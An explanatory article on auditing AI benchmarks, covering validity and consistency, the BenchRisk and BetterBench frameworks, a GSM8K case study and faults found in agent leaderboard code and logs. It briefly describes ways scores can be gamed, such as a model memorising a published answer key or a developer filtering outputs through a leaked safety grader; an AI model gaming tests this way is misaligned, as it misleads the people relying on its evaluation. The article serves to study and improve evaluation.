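# Auditing the reliability of AI benchmarks: methods and evidence

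## What a benchmark audit examines

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which people use to compare AI systems or support decisions about them. A benchmark audit examines whether the benchmark measures what people say it measures and whether someone can safely base a decision on its scores.

Benchmarks strongly influence the direction of AI research. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives two historical examples. In 1987, a speech benchmark from DARPA, the US military's research agency, showed that the leading AI methods could not beat simple statistical ones, which helped cause a long funding shortage. In 2012, a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and set off the deep learning boom. Companies now use benchmark scores to market new models, and legislators have written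 benchmarks into the EU AI Act. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications on the shortcomings of benchmarks and concluded that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they are used to test.

### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a benchmark contains 1,000 arithmetic problems, and its creators say it measures mathematical reasoning. Mathematical reasoning is then the construct, the property they mean to measure. One task (or "item") reads: "A teacher needs 30 pencils. A shop sells them in boxes of 12. How many boxes must the teacher buy?"

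The harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and collects its responses, sends this question with an instruction to end with a number. The model writes out some working and ends with "3". The grader then determines whether the response passes. In this benchmark, the grader is a few lines of code that compare the last number in the response with the answer key, the set of reference answers that the benchmark treats as correct. (Other benchmarks use software tests, human graders or a second AI model as judge.) The key has 3, so the response passes. A metric then combines the results of all 1,000 tasks into one figure. The model passed 870 tasks, so it scores 87%, and a leaderboard lists that score beside those of other models. Finally, people use the score to make claims about the model. The developer might write that it is strong at mathematical reasoning, or a school might conclude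 that it can tutor ten-year-olds.

A fault in any of these parts can spoil the result:

| Part | A possible fault | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The question asks how many boxes the teacher "needs", so 2.5 is a fair answer too | Models fail for a reasonable reading |
| Answer key | The key has 2 | Correct responses fail, and a model that rounds down by mistake passes |
| Grader | A response ends "3 boxes, with 6 pencils to spare", and the code picks out the 6 | Chatty models lose marks that terse ones keep |
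| Harness | The software cuts off every response after 50 words | Models that write out their working never reach the answer |
| Metric | One average covers 900 easy problems and 100 hard ones | A model can fail every hard problem and still score 90% |
| Leaderboard | One developer reports the best of five attempts, another reports the first | The weaker model can rank higher |
| Claim | The school infers teaching skill from the ability to solve problems | The score is accurate and the conclusion has no support |

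Faults in a benchmark often affect some models more than others. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 entries in the answer key are wrong. A model that solves every problem correctly scores 96%, and ranks below one that scores 100% by memorising the published key, mistakes included. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an account of university research on benchmark flaws, warns that flawed benchmarks can promote weaker models and penalise better ones.

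Errors in an answer key can also hide a model's real mistakes. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* describes this problem as pervasive. Once developers know that about 4% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that scores 95% appears to have solved the benchmark. They can attribute nearly all the missed tasks to the key, and nobody checks how many were the model's own errors. Auditors call a task broken when its result does not show whether the model did what the question required.

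### Auditing a benchmark and evaluating a model

An auditor examines the benchmark that an evaluator uses to measure a model. On the pencil benchmark, the evaluator reports that the model scored 87%. The auditor reads the 130 failed responses, finds that 40 were correct, and reports that the benchmark understated the model's score by four percentage points. The auditor should also read a sample of the passed responses, since a wrong answer key can give credit for a wrong answer.

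A careful evaluator does a small audit before choosing a benchmark. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union. It advises evaluators to write down exactly what each candidate benchmark is supposed to measure, to judge from the benchmark's construction and past use how accurate that description is, and to inspect tasks by hand where they can.

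Some faults come from a single evaluation, not the benchmark. NAAIMES warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, for example because a bug affects the software or the provider stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save money. The model then scores low on a sound test. An auditor who finds a surprising score has to rule this out before blaming the benchmark.

### Validity, consistency and reliability

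Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score. A claim that a benchmark is valid is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the score is supposed to mean and for which purpose. Validity is hard to establish because nobody can observe an ability such as mathematical reasoning directly. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because a benchmark gives indirect evidence about an abstract construct for which no definite metric exists.

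Specialists in educational testing name two common ways a test can fail to measure its construct well, both listed in the *Assessment Glossary* of the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important aspects of the ability. The pencil benchmark, for example, covers only a small part of mathematical reasoning because it has no geometry or proofs. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something unrelated to the ability affects the scores, such as a model's habit of ending its responses with an extra number. Many benchmark creators do little to rule out either problem. *The Benchmark Trap* summarises a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that more than half used a contested definition of the construct or none at all, and that slightly fewer than half had no reported justification or evidence that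 they measured it.

Consistency is how little a score changes when someone measures the same system again. Measurement theorists usually call this property reliability. In classical test theory, as NCME defines it, a score is a sum:

observed score = true score + random error

A common index of consistency divides the variance of the true scores by the variance of the observed scores, which is the true variance plus the error variance. Suppose the true scores of a mixed group of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and repeated runs of any one model vary with a standard deviation of 2. The index is 100 / (100 + 4), or about 0.96. If the true scores of the leading models have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the index for that group is 4 / (4 + 4), or 0.5, so half the variance in their observed scores is chance. A benchmark can therefore separate strong models from weak ones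 and still be poor at ranking the leading models.

The "true score" in this formula is misleadingly named, because it is the average a model would get over endless repetitions of the same test and so includes the effect of every fault that repeats. A wrong answer key, for example, lowers each run by the same amount and leaves the index unchanged. High consistency is therefore necessary but far from sufficient. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, likewise notes that a benchmark can reproduce its score perfectly while missing much of the construct it is meant to measure.

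*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability more broadly, as a benchmark's ability to inform real-world decisions in a stated context, for a specified time, with no failures. A failure mode is any way in which the benchmark could give its user faulty information for a decision. The definition borrows from reliability engineering, where investigators of an air accident look beyond the pilot's error to causes such as poor training or a missing warning light. The paper also introduces BenchRisk, a method for rating benchmarks by how well their creators have guarded against misleading users.

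Consistency is one of five dimensions in this scheme. The others are correctness, comprehensiveness (how much of the relevant ground the tasks cover), intelligibility (whether users understand the result) and longevity (how well the benchmark holds up over time). If developers train new models on the pencil problems after they are published, the result is contamination, which means exposure to tasks or answers before a test. Repeated runs may still agree to a tenth of a point, so a measurement theorist would find the scores as reliable as ever, but a school could no longer use them to judge how a model handles new problems.

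No benchmark literally meets the standard of "with no failures". McGregor and colleagues concede that the only benchmark that is always reliable is one that nobody uses, and in practice BenchRisk scores how far creators have reduced each risk. The broad definition still seems right for an audit, because a stale or confusing score can mislead a buyer as easily as an unstable one. Calling the statistical property "consistency" distinguishes it from this broader sense of reliability. Researchers also write about the reliability of AI systems themselves, which is a separate matter because a reliable benchmark may show that a model is unreliable. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on work about AI agents, uses the term in this sense.

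### Benchmarks for research and benchmarks for decisions

How much a benchmark's weakness matters depends on who uses the scores. In 2021, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues defined a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. McGregor and colleagues adapt this definition by replacing the researchers with users who consume the benchmark "to inform their decision making", which makes benchmark creators responsible for much more.

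Researchers want a benchmark's tasks and answers to be public so that they can reproduce each other's results and see where a model fails. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* recounts that statisticians had long prescribed keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. The field advanced quickly anyway. But public answers are a problem for someone deciding whether to deploy a model, because contamination makes the score a less accurate measure of the model's ability. That person is better served by a holdout set, meaning tasks or answers that the benchmark's creators withhold from model developers.

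ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills, has a public version that anyone can download and a private version that the organisers tightly control for competitions. AILuminate is a safety benchmark for commercial AI products, and AILuminate's creators withheld their grader as well. A developer with the grader could build it into a product, filter out every response it would mark unsafe, and get a perfect safety score.

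McGregor and colleagues see a conflict between using benchmarks for research and using them for decision-making only over longevity. Researchers and decision-makers both want correct answer keys, adequate coverage, stable scores and clear reporting. A benchmark that serves research well isn't defective just because it is a poor basis for buying software. But companies report research benchmarks for commercial products regardless of what the creators intended, so an auditor has to look at how people actually use the score.

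### Who audits, and what depends on the answer

A benchmark's creators can audit it and know the most about it, but they have a stake in its reputation. AI developers run benchmarks constantly and are well placed to notice broken tasks, although a developer with a disappointing score has a motive to blame the test. Academic researchers audit other people's benchmarks, as the team in the Stanford HAI account does. Independent evaluators and public bodies do similar work for businesses and governments. These groups overlap. The BenchRisk team, for example, included people from Google, Stanford and an independent research institute. Team members had co-authored three of the 26 benchmarks they rated, and they flagged those three in their results.

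Benchmark auditors vary, as do the decisions at stake. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions decisions about buying and installing AI systems. Developers allocate research money and computing resources partly based on benchmark scores. Eriksson and colleagues say benchmarks will help regulators decide which general-purpose models to classify as posing systemic risks under the EU AI Act.

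No single audit can settle all of these. If an auditor finds that the pencil benchmark has a correct key, stable scores and no sign of contamination, that supports the claim that one model solves short word problems in English better than another. It gives the school almost no evidence about tutoring, because a tutor must also explain a method and notice where a child went wrong, and the benchmark tests neither. Even a benchmark that does badly in an audit can suit a narrower use. *EvalSafetyGap* observes that a benchmark unsuitable as a broad label of capability may still be useful if its scores respond to a meaningful change. A developer who wants to know whether a new training method improved arithmetic needs little more than that. An audit therefore supports or weakens a particular claim for a particular use, and cannot certify a benchmark for every use.

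The finding also goes out of date. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which covers risk assessment in general, requires organisations to decide how long an assessment can legitimately inform decisions and what would make it obsolete. A leaked answer key or a new version of the grader would be enough to make a benchmark audit obsolete.

### Four sources of evidence

Auditors draw on four sources of evidence. The first is documentation, which consists of papers, code, descriptions of the data and instructions for users. The second is public claims that the creators and others make about the benchmark and its scores. The third is operator knowledge, meaning non-public facts about how people built and run the benchmark, such as who has seen the answers. The fourth is the auditor's own tests.

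Each bears differently on the same question. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether developers could have trained on the pencil problems:

- The documentation shows whether the creators ever published the answers.
- A public claim might be a line on the website promising that no developer has had access.
- The operators can check their access logs and contracts, and may know that a paying partner received a copy.
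- For a test, the auditor can write fresh problems of the same difficulty and see whether a model does markedly worse on them than on the originals.

The division between public and inside information comes from BenchRisk, which McGregor and colleagues adapted from *Special Publication 800-30*, the NIST guide on information security. The guide requires assessors to settle five things before they begin: the assessment's purpose, scope, assumptions and constraints, sources of information, and method of analysis. Under sources, McGregor and colleagues listed "public statements" for outside scorers and "insider knowledge" for benchmark authors who score their own work. Public statements include both documentation and public claims, which are worth keeping apart because claims on a website may go beyond what the technical paper supports.

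The borrowed procedure fits benchmarks imperfectly because an organisation assessing its own computer systems can pull its security logs and incident reports, whereas an outside auditor of a benchmark usually has to ask for such evidence. For this reason, McGregor and colleagues expect benchmark authors' own scores to be more accurate than outside ones, and they warn that their outside scores are probably too low. But they assume honest reporting and do not plan to require evidence from authors who describe their own practices, so the scores from the best-informed source are also the hardest to check.

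Auditors can run their own tests to check what creators and operators say, but these tests can mislead too. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) audited their own audit of five safety benchmarks and found that implementation details not visible in the reported numbers could by themselves produce a conclusion.

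## Establishing what the benchmark's creators claim

An auditor begins by collecting the public statements that a benchmark's creators have made about it, because these determine which claims the audit has to test. The statements also commit the creators to a position. If they have promised that no developer has seen the answers, they cannot respond to a leak by saying they never meant the test to be secret.

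Creators' public claims about a benchmark are weak evidence on their own, because creators want people to use it, and even honest creators can be mistaken or leave things out. For example, FrontierMath's creators did not at first disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems. When creators admit a flaw, that is stronger evidence than their favorable claims, because they gain little by inventing one.

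### Collecting and dating the claims

The auditor searches the creators' papers, websites, launch posts, leaderboards and interviews for claims about the benchmark. For each claim, they copy the exact words, save the page, and note who made the claim, when, and which version of the benchmark it refers to.

Dates matter because web pages can stay online after their content is out of date. Scale AI's *Math*, a leaderboard page from a company that supplies training data, has a notice under its title that the company deprecated the leaderboard as of January 2025. Another copy on the company's websites has no such notice there. Both copies still describe mathematics and reasoning as among the most important unsolved problems for language models "right now", and a reader of the second copy could easily think that claim is current. Creators and users also change their minds. OpenAI endorsed SWE-Bench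 Pro, a programming benchmark, and later retracted the endorsement, so an auditor who had saved only the first statement would misreport OpenAI's position.

Benchmark creators can be franker in interviews than in papers. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two staff members who build benchmarks at the research organisation Epoch AI discuss the gap between benchmarks and reality, and whether a benchmark for artificial general intelligence can exist. But Epoch published an edited transcript, so an auditor should check the recording before relying on the exact wording.

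Claims can conflict even within one paper. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. In the main text, they write that human problem writers created the problems. In the appendix, they add that they gave the writers sample questions generated by GPT-3, an early language model, and allowed them to use these questions unchanged. The appendix is more specific and probably more accurate, but far more people will have read the main text. The auditor records both statements and asks the creators how many of the generated questions are in the dataset.

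### Sorting claims by the evidence that would test them

Most claims about a benchmark concern its construct, the quality of its tasks, the secrecy of its test data or its suitable uses. Each kind needs different evidence:

| Kind of claim | What GSM8K's creators claimed | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The problems are useful for probing "informal reasoning ability" | Scores on other tests of reasoning and on tests of unrelated abilities; results on reworded problems |
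| Task quality | Fewer than 2% of problems contain errors that break them | Careful people solve a random sample again without seeing the key |
| Secrecy | None: they published the full dataset | For a benchmark that does promise secrecy, access records and a comparison with fresh problems |
| Suitable uses | Diagnosing the failures of models and supporting research | Whether scores predict results in the proposed use |

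When Cobbe and colleagues refer to "held-out" test performance, they mean only that they kept about 1,000 test problems separate from the 7,500 they offered for training. The test problems were not secret, because anyone could download both sets.

Construct claims are the hardest to test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the two classic requirements, using mathematics as the example. Convergent validity means that models that do well on one benchmark of mathematical reasoning tend to do well on others. Discriminant validity means that scores on these benchmarks are more closely related to each other than to scores on tests of other abilities. Without the second requirement, a benchmark of almost anything could pass as a test of mathematics, as long as better models did better on it.

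### Breaking a broad claim into steps

Suppose a school reads that a model scored 95% on GSM8K, and concludes that the model reasons well enough about mathematics to check pupils' homework. That conclusion depends on four separate statements:

1. The tasks are correct, meaning that each problem has one defensible answer and the key contains it.
2. The grader is right, so correct responses pass and incorrect ones fail.
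3. The tasks represent the construct, here mathematical reasoning.
4. The construct matters for the decision, here whether to let the model check homework.

If an auditor is 90% sure of each statement, and the doubts about them are unrelated, the auditor should be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Good evidence for one statement can't make up for a failure in another.

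To check that the problems in GSM8K were correct, Cobbe and colleagues had workers solve every problem again, then repaired or discarded those on which the answers differed. They repeated the check on a smaller subset and found disagreement on 1.7% of problems, which is the basis for their estimate that "less than 2 percent" contain breaking errors. They add that a larger share may contain subtle errors. The check can also miss errors because two workers can misread a question in the same way.

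Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 300 of the problems to several leading models and inspected by hand every problem that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 problems as badly written and corrected the answer to one more, for an error rate of 9%, though their introduction gives 5% for GSM8K. One rejected problem begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty. Their method misses any problem where all the models agreed with a faulty answer key, so the true rate could be higher. The creators' figure looks too low whether the rate is 5% or 9%.

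**Is the grader right?** GSM8K's creators checked only the final answer, and they acknowledge that a model can reach the right number through flawed reasoning. This is a serious problem for a claim that the model reasons, but hardly matters for a claim that it gets school problems right. The auditor also has to find out which grader and harness produced the 95%, because evaluators set up the test differently. The creators gave their own models a calculator. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) followed a common rule that looks for the phrase "The final answer is" and otherwise takes the last number in the response. A wordy model can lose marks under that rule, as on the pencil benchmark.

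GSM8K covers a narrow part of mathematical reasoning, because its problems take two to eight steps of mostly basic arithmetic and need nothing beyond early algebra. Models might also have memorised the problems, so *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* compared their accuracy on GSM8K with their accuracy on new problems of matched difficulty. It reports that accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the new problems, but that many models, especially the leading ones, showed little sign of overfitting to GSM8K. This supports the claim that strong models can solve problems of this kind, but it doesn't test them on the rest of mathematics.

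Critics' claims need the same scrutiny. The GSM-Symbolic study made 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K problems by changing names and numbers, and found that the accuracy of 25 models fell. It concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of those models with a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others, since 50 variants of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. Analysed individually, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, although the first study had said otherwise, and this accounted for the change in four of the eight. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication, concludes that the original findings no longer describe leading models, but also that success on these problems shows robust elementary arithmetic, not formal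 reasoning.

Checking homework, like tutoring, requires noticing where a child went wrong, and no GSM8K problem tests that. The creators never said the benchmark was suitable for this use, so the school, or the company selling the model, is responsible for testing it on real homework. The evidence supports only the much narrower claim that leading models can solve most school word problems, including ones they have not seen before.

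### How well creators support their claims

GSM8K's creators explained more than many benchmark creators do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the review of 445 language-model benchmarks that *The Benchmark Trap* summarises. The team started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, a language model screened out all but 522, and human reviewers made the final selection.

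Twenty-nine expert reviewers then answered a fixed set of questions about each article: what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored responses and what its authors claimed. Most articles had only one reviewer, but a second reviewer also assessed a random 46. Average agreement on those was 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to two reviewers agreeing about 76% of the time. The percentages below are therefore good guides to common practice, but not precise to the decimal point.

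About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring. Reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Of all 445 benchmarks, then, about 22% had no definition, 37% had a contested one and 41% had a widely agreed one.

Sampling was often weak too. About 12% of benchmarks took tasks only from easily obtained sources, and another 27% did so for some of their tasks. Only 17% used any random sampling. Tasks from convenient sources can give misleading results. The AIME, for example, is a school mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on it would not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

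Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some evidence of construct validity appeared in 53%, but the standard was lenient, since the reviewers counted articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

The review ends with eight recommendations, which Bean and colleagues try out on GSM8K:

| Recommendation | Their assessment of GSM8K |
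|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Clear, but creators should assess reading comprehension and logical reasoning separately |
| Measure only that | Arithmetic slips can lower scores; models could give an expression for the grader to calculate |
| Choose representative tasks | Varied prompts for writers and human checks; reworded questions would help |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not a problem, since the creators built a new dataset |
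| Prepare for contamination | Needs withheld tasks, and a unique marker string that reveals the data in training sets |
| Compare models statistically | A large sample, with several runs and standard deviations |
| Analyse errors | The creators did not do this |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Explains how it improves on earlier datasets, but not how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning in general |

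The reviewers consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but they are doubtful when people also treat it as a measure of logical reasoning. The list works well as a set of questions for an auditor, although the reviewers don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item.

The review covered only conference papers, so it left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and those published in specialist journals. Its keyword search would have missed GSM8K, because neither the title nor the abstract of that paper contains the word "benchmark". Creators may also have made checks that they didn't report. The reviewers did not solve the tasks again or run any models, so their figures measure how often creators supported their claims, not how often the claims were false.

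### Claims to measure general ability

The broadest claims about what a benchmark measures are the hardest to support. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no fixed dataset can measure a general ability such as "language understanding". The title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. The museum has arbitrary rooms, including one for carrots, and a door labelled "Everything Else" that leads outside.

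Their main examples are ImageNet and GLUE, a set of language tasks. GLUE's creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing and complicated file formats. They did not use a theory of language to choose the tasks, and every task was in English. ImageNet's creators took its categories from an existing database of English words, and 45% of its images came from the United States, compared with about 1% each from China and India.

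Other people then broadened the claims as they repeated them. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that its model had beaten human performance on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, and called this "an important milestone toward general AI". An auditor should therefore record the creators' claims separately from other people's. GLUE's creators had, however, encouraged the broad reading by putting "General Language Understanding" in the name.

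Raji and colleagues do not think that adding tasks would make a benchmark complete. They accept that benchmarks are useful for specific, well-described tasks, but recommend other methods, such as error analysis and adversarial testing, for investigating broader abilities.

The best reply is that a test can measure something general without containing everything. Psychologists have known for over a century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a few varied tasks can give a fair estimate of a common ability. The same pattern appears in AI models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations on twelve current benchmarks covering academic knowledge, coding, instruction following and professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and a single dimension accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically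 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts it at 90% for five benchmarks, including GSM8K, but with only 19 models.

This is a serious objection to the museum analogy because it shows that arbitrary collections of tasks can still yield a score that predicts performance on other tasks. But it doesn't show what the common dimension is. Zhu found that a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor, so part of what looks like general ability is newer models being better at most things. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to about 60%, but it remained dominant.

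A single score also loses information. Zhu used eleven of the benchmarks to predict scores on the twelfth, and using several factors was modestly more accurate than using one, at least with the linear methods that worked best. The choice of models can also make a single scale appear to fit the data better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates one capability score per model, leaves out systems that developers had heavily optimised for a particular benchmark.

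The common dimension also weakens claims that a benchmark measures one specific ability. If GSM8K scores rise and fall with scores on general knowledge and programming, its correlation with other mathematics tests is poor evidence that it measures mathematics in particular. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats this overlap as a limitation of current testing, because many benchmarks appear to measure the same thing. Raji and colleagues' warning about labels therefore still holds. A varied set of benchmarks can show that one model is broadly more capable than another on similar tasks, but a creator who calls the result "language understanding" or "general intelligence" needs further evidence for the name.

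### What practitioners take from the claims

People who use benchmarks at work already seem to discount their creators' broad claims. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who work in research, product development or policy, including some who had decided against using benchmarks. Nearly all used scores to compare models. A bad score could stop a project, but a good one was rarely enough to settle whether to release a model.

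Researchers were the most willing to treat an improved score as success, partly because journals and conferences expect it. People in product and policy roles wanted to know whether a model was good enough, not just whether it was better than the last one. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but much less useful for comparing the health of two people. Another interviewee asked whether a buyer should rely on models that all score between 70% and 80% on a legal benchmark or wait for 99%. A venture capitalist said that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda", and many interviewees built their own tests around their actual use.

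Nineteen interviews can't show how common these views are. Hardy and colleagues found participants partly through personal networks and recommendations, most participants were men, and people may have described their decisions as more careful than they were. The interviews took place in September 2024, before many of today's benchmarks existed. Still, the distinction between "better" and "good enough" helps sort claims about suitable uses, because a claim of "good enough" needs a threshold tied to the decision, which few benchmark scores include.

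Using benchmarks to compare models is also less safe than the interviewees assumed. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out that nobody outside the developers knows what a model saw in training, and that a model that has seen more material resembling the test can outscore a better one. Even if a creator claims only that a benchmark ranks models correctly, which is a smaller claim, the auditor still has to check it.

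## Reading the documentation and code

After learning what a benchmark's creators claim, an auditor finds out how they built the benchmark and how it produces a score. Most of the evidence is in eight kinds of document. The auditor saves a dated copy of each, as with public claims.

| Document | What an auditor can learn from it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The intended construct, the method and the first results | Everything that changed after publication |
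| Data description | Where the tasks came from and how creators chose them | Later edits to the tasks |
| Annotation instructions | What workers had to count as correct | Whether they followed the instructions |
| Repository | Prompts, settings and the harness | Differences from the copy the creators ran |
| Grader code | The exact rule for passing a response | How the rule worked on real responses |
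| Change log | What changed, and when | The effect on scores |
| Issue tracker | Errors that users found, and how the creators replied | Errors that nobody reported |
| Evaluation logs | The prompt, response and score for each task in one run | Faults in the logging itself |

Code and logs are most useful when the code is the version that produced the logs, but outsiders can't always match the two. Epoch AI explains in its *benchmarking hub update* that its logs store the prompt, response and score for each question. The code it shares may differ slightly from the code its staff ran, and it tracks the exact revision internally.

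### Comparing the documents

The auditor follows one procedure at a time, starting with the paper, which is the best evidence of what the creators intended. The auditor then reads the code for that procedure and the logs, which are usually the best evidence of what happened. On the pencil benchmark, the creators might write in their paper that they check the model's final answer, while their code takes the last number in the response. The log would then show that the response ending "3 boxes, with 6 pencils to spare" failed because the code extracted the 6.

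This kind of comparison can overturn a published result. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) audited two leaderboards for AI agents using only their public code and records, without running any models. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs each model inside a scaffold, software that lets it take a series of actions. In one HAL test, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. On the tasks that involve the booking database, HAL's general-purpose scaffold scored 13 percentage points lower than a scaffold written for this test. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents are much worse at specialised work.

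The code suggested another explanation. The grader runs only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent takes a closing action, such as transferring the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose scaffold often sent one last message and quit without triggering either event, so the harness recorded a score of zero. Liu found from the logs that the grader had graded 98% of the specialised scaffold's conversations but only 51% of the general-purpose one's. When Liu applied the benchmark's own rule to the ungraded conversations, the general-purpose scaffold's accuracy rose from 30% to 43% and the overall gap closed.

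The correction helps the general-purpose scaffold less than it appears to, because most of the gain came from tasks where the right outcome is an unchanged database, and an agent that did nothing would pass those too. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%. The scaffold still trailed for seven of the nine models, although some of those gaps were too small to mean much.

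HAL's cost figures had a simpler fault: its logging software recorded some calls to a model twice, and the harness added up both records. This exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs but left 46 correct, so it distorted comparisons between models. HAL's paper says that redundant logged calls were removed before transcripts were analysed, but the code that produced the cost column did not do this. An auditor who read only the paper would probably have thought the problem was solved.

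The harness also logged steps that the agent did not take. The grader replayed the reference solution in the agent's environment to work out the correct outcome, and the harness recorded those steps as the agent's actions. The replayed steps appear in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the log lists the full correct sequence.

Liu's second case, τ²-bench, shows why an auditor should test the entries in a change log. The maintainers listed corrections to its airline tasks in one release without warning that old and new scores were not comparable. They had changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. When Liu regraded 800 old conversations under the new criteria, 77 results flipped, and the changes in models' scores ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 2.5.

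HAL's maintainers confirmed all three faults within five weeks and added warnings to the leaderboard, though by early November they had not corrected the archived numbers. Liu could find the faults only because HAL had published its logs. A leaderboard with the same faults that published only scores would seem to have fewer of them, so auditors shouldn't be too hard on creators for mistakes found in logs they chose to publish.

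### BetterBench: 46 practices and 24 benchmarks

Such close reading is slow, and two auditors may look for different things. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a fixed list of 46 good practices, based on published research and interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. The list leaves out practices that suit only some benchmarks or that outsiders can't easily verify.

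| Stage of a benchmark's life | Practices | Examples | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 14 | Define the construct; report human performance | 10.8 |
| Implementation | 10 | Publish the grader code; provide a script that reproduces the results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | 19 | Describe the data's origin; state limitations; report uncertainty | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | 3 | Check the code every year; answer users' reports | 9.6 |

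At least two reviewers independently scored each benchmark using only the developers' published material, then agreed on a result. A practice earned 15 points if the developers followed it fully, 10 if they followed it partly, 5 if they acknowledged the issue without acting on it, and 0 otherwise. The reviewers treated an average of 10 as reasonably good.

They averaged the design practices into one score and the other 32 practices into a "usability" score. Documentation accounts for 19 of those 32, or about 59% of the usability score when every practice applies, while maintenance accounts for about 9%. An abandoned benchmark can therefore still get a good usability score if it is well documented.

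The team assessed 16 benchmarks for foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and eight for other systems, such as game-playing agents. The benchmarks were weakest on replication. Reviewers found no easy-to-run script for reproducing the original results of 17 benchmarks and only a partial one for four more, so an outsider could fully reproduce the results of only three this way. For 14 of the 24, the developers reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty.

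The other ten benchmarks, or 42%, reported such statistics, whereas only 16% of the conference papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used them to compare models. The difference is unsurprising because the BetterBench team favoured widely used benchmarks and gave full credit for an uncertainty estimate on a single model.

MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, had the lowest overall score at 5.5. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Reuel and colleagues point out that developers of leading models reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

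The BetterBench scores are now out of date. The team promised to maintain a "living repository" and still promises updates on the database page. But in September 2026 the home page still described 24 benchmarks and included an invitation to meet the team at a conference held in December 2024. An auditor can reuse the questions but should answer them again from current documents.

BetterBench's documents also conflict. The conference's abstract page gives 40 practices and 25 benchmarks, while the full paper gives 46 practices and 24 benchmarks. The full paper's figures are better to quote because its appendices list every practice and benchmark.

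### One checklist entry, from question to score

One of the 46 practices is to report the statistical significance or uncertainty of the results for at least one model. To score the pencil benchmark on it, an auditor searches the paper, appendices, website and repository for repeated runs, standard deviations and confidence intervals. Under BetterBench's rules, the possible findings lead to these scores:

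| What the auditor finds | Points |
|---|---|
| One score per model and no discussion of uncertainty | 0 |
| A remark that future work should measure uncertainty | 5 |
| A limit on how much results should vary between training runs | 10 |
| Significance tests on one model's results, with a margin of error | 15 |
| A statement that the benchmark always gives exactly the same result | 15 |

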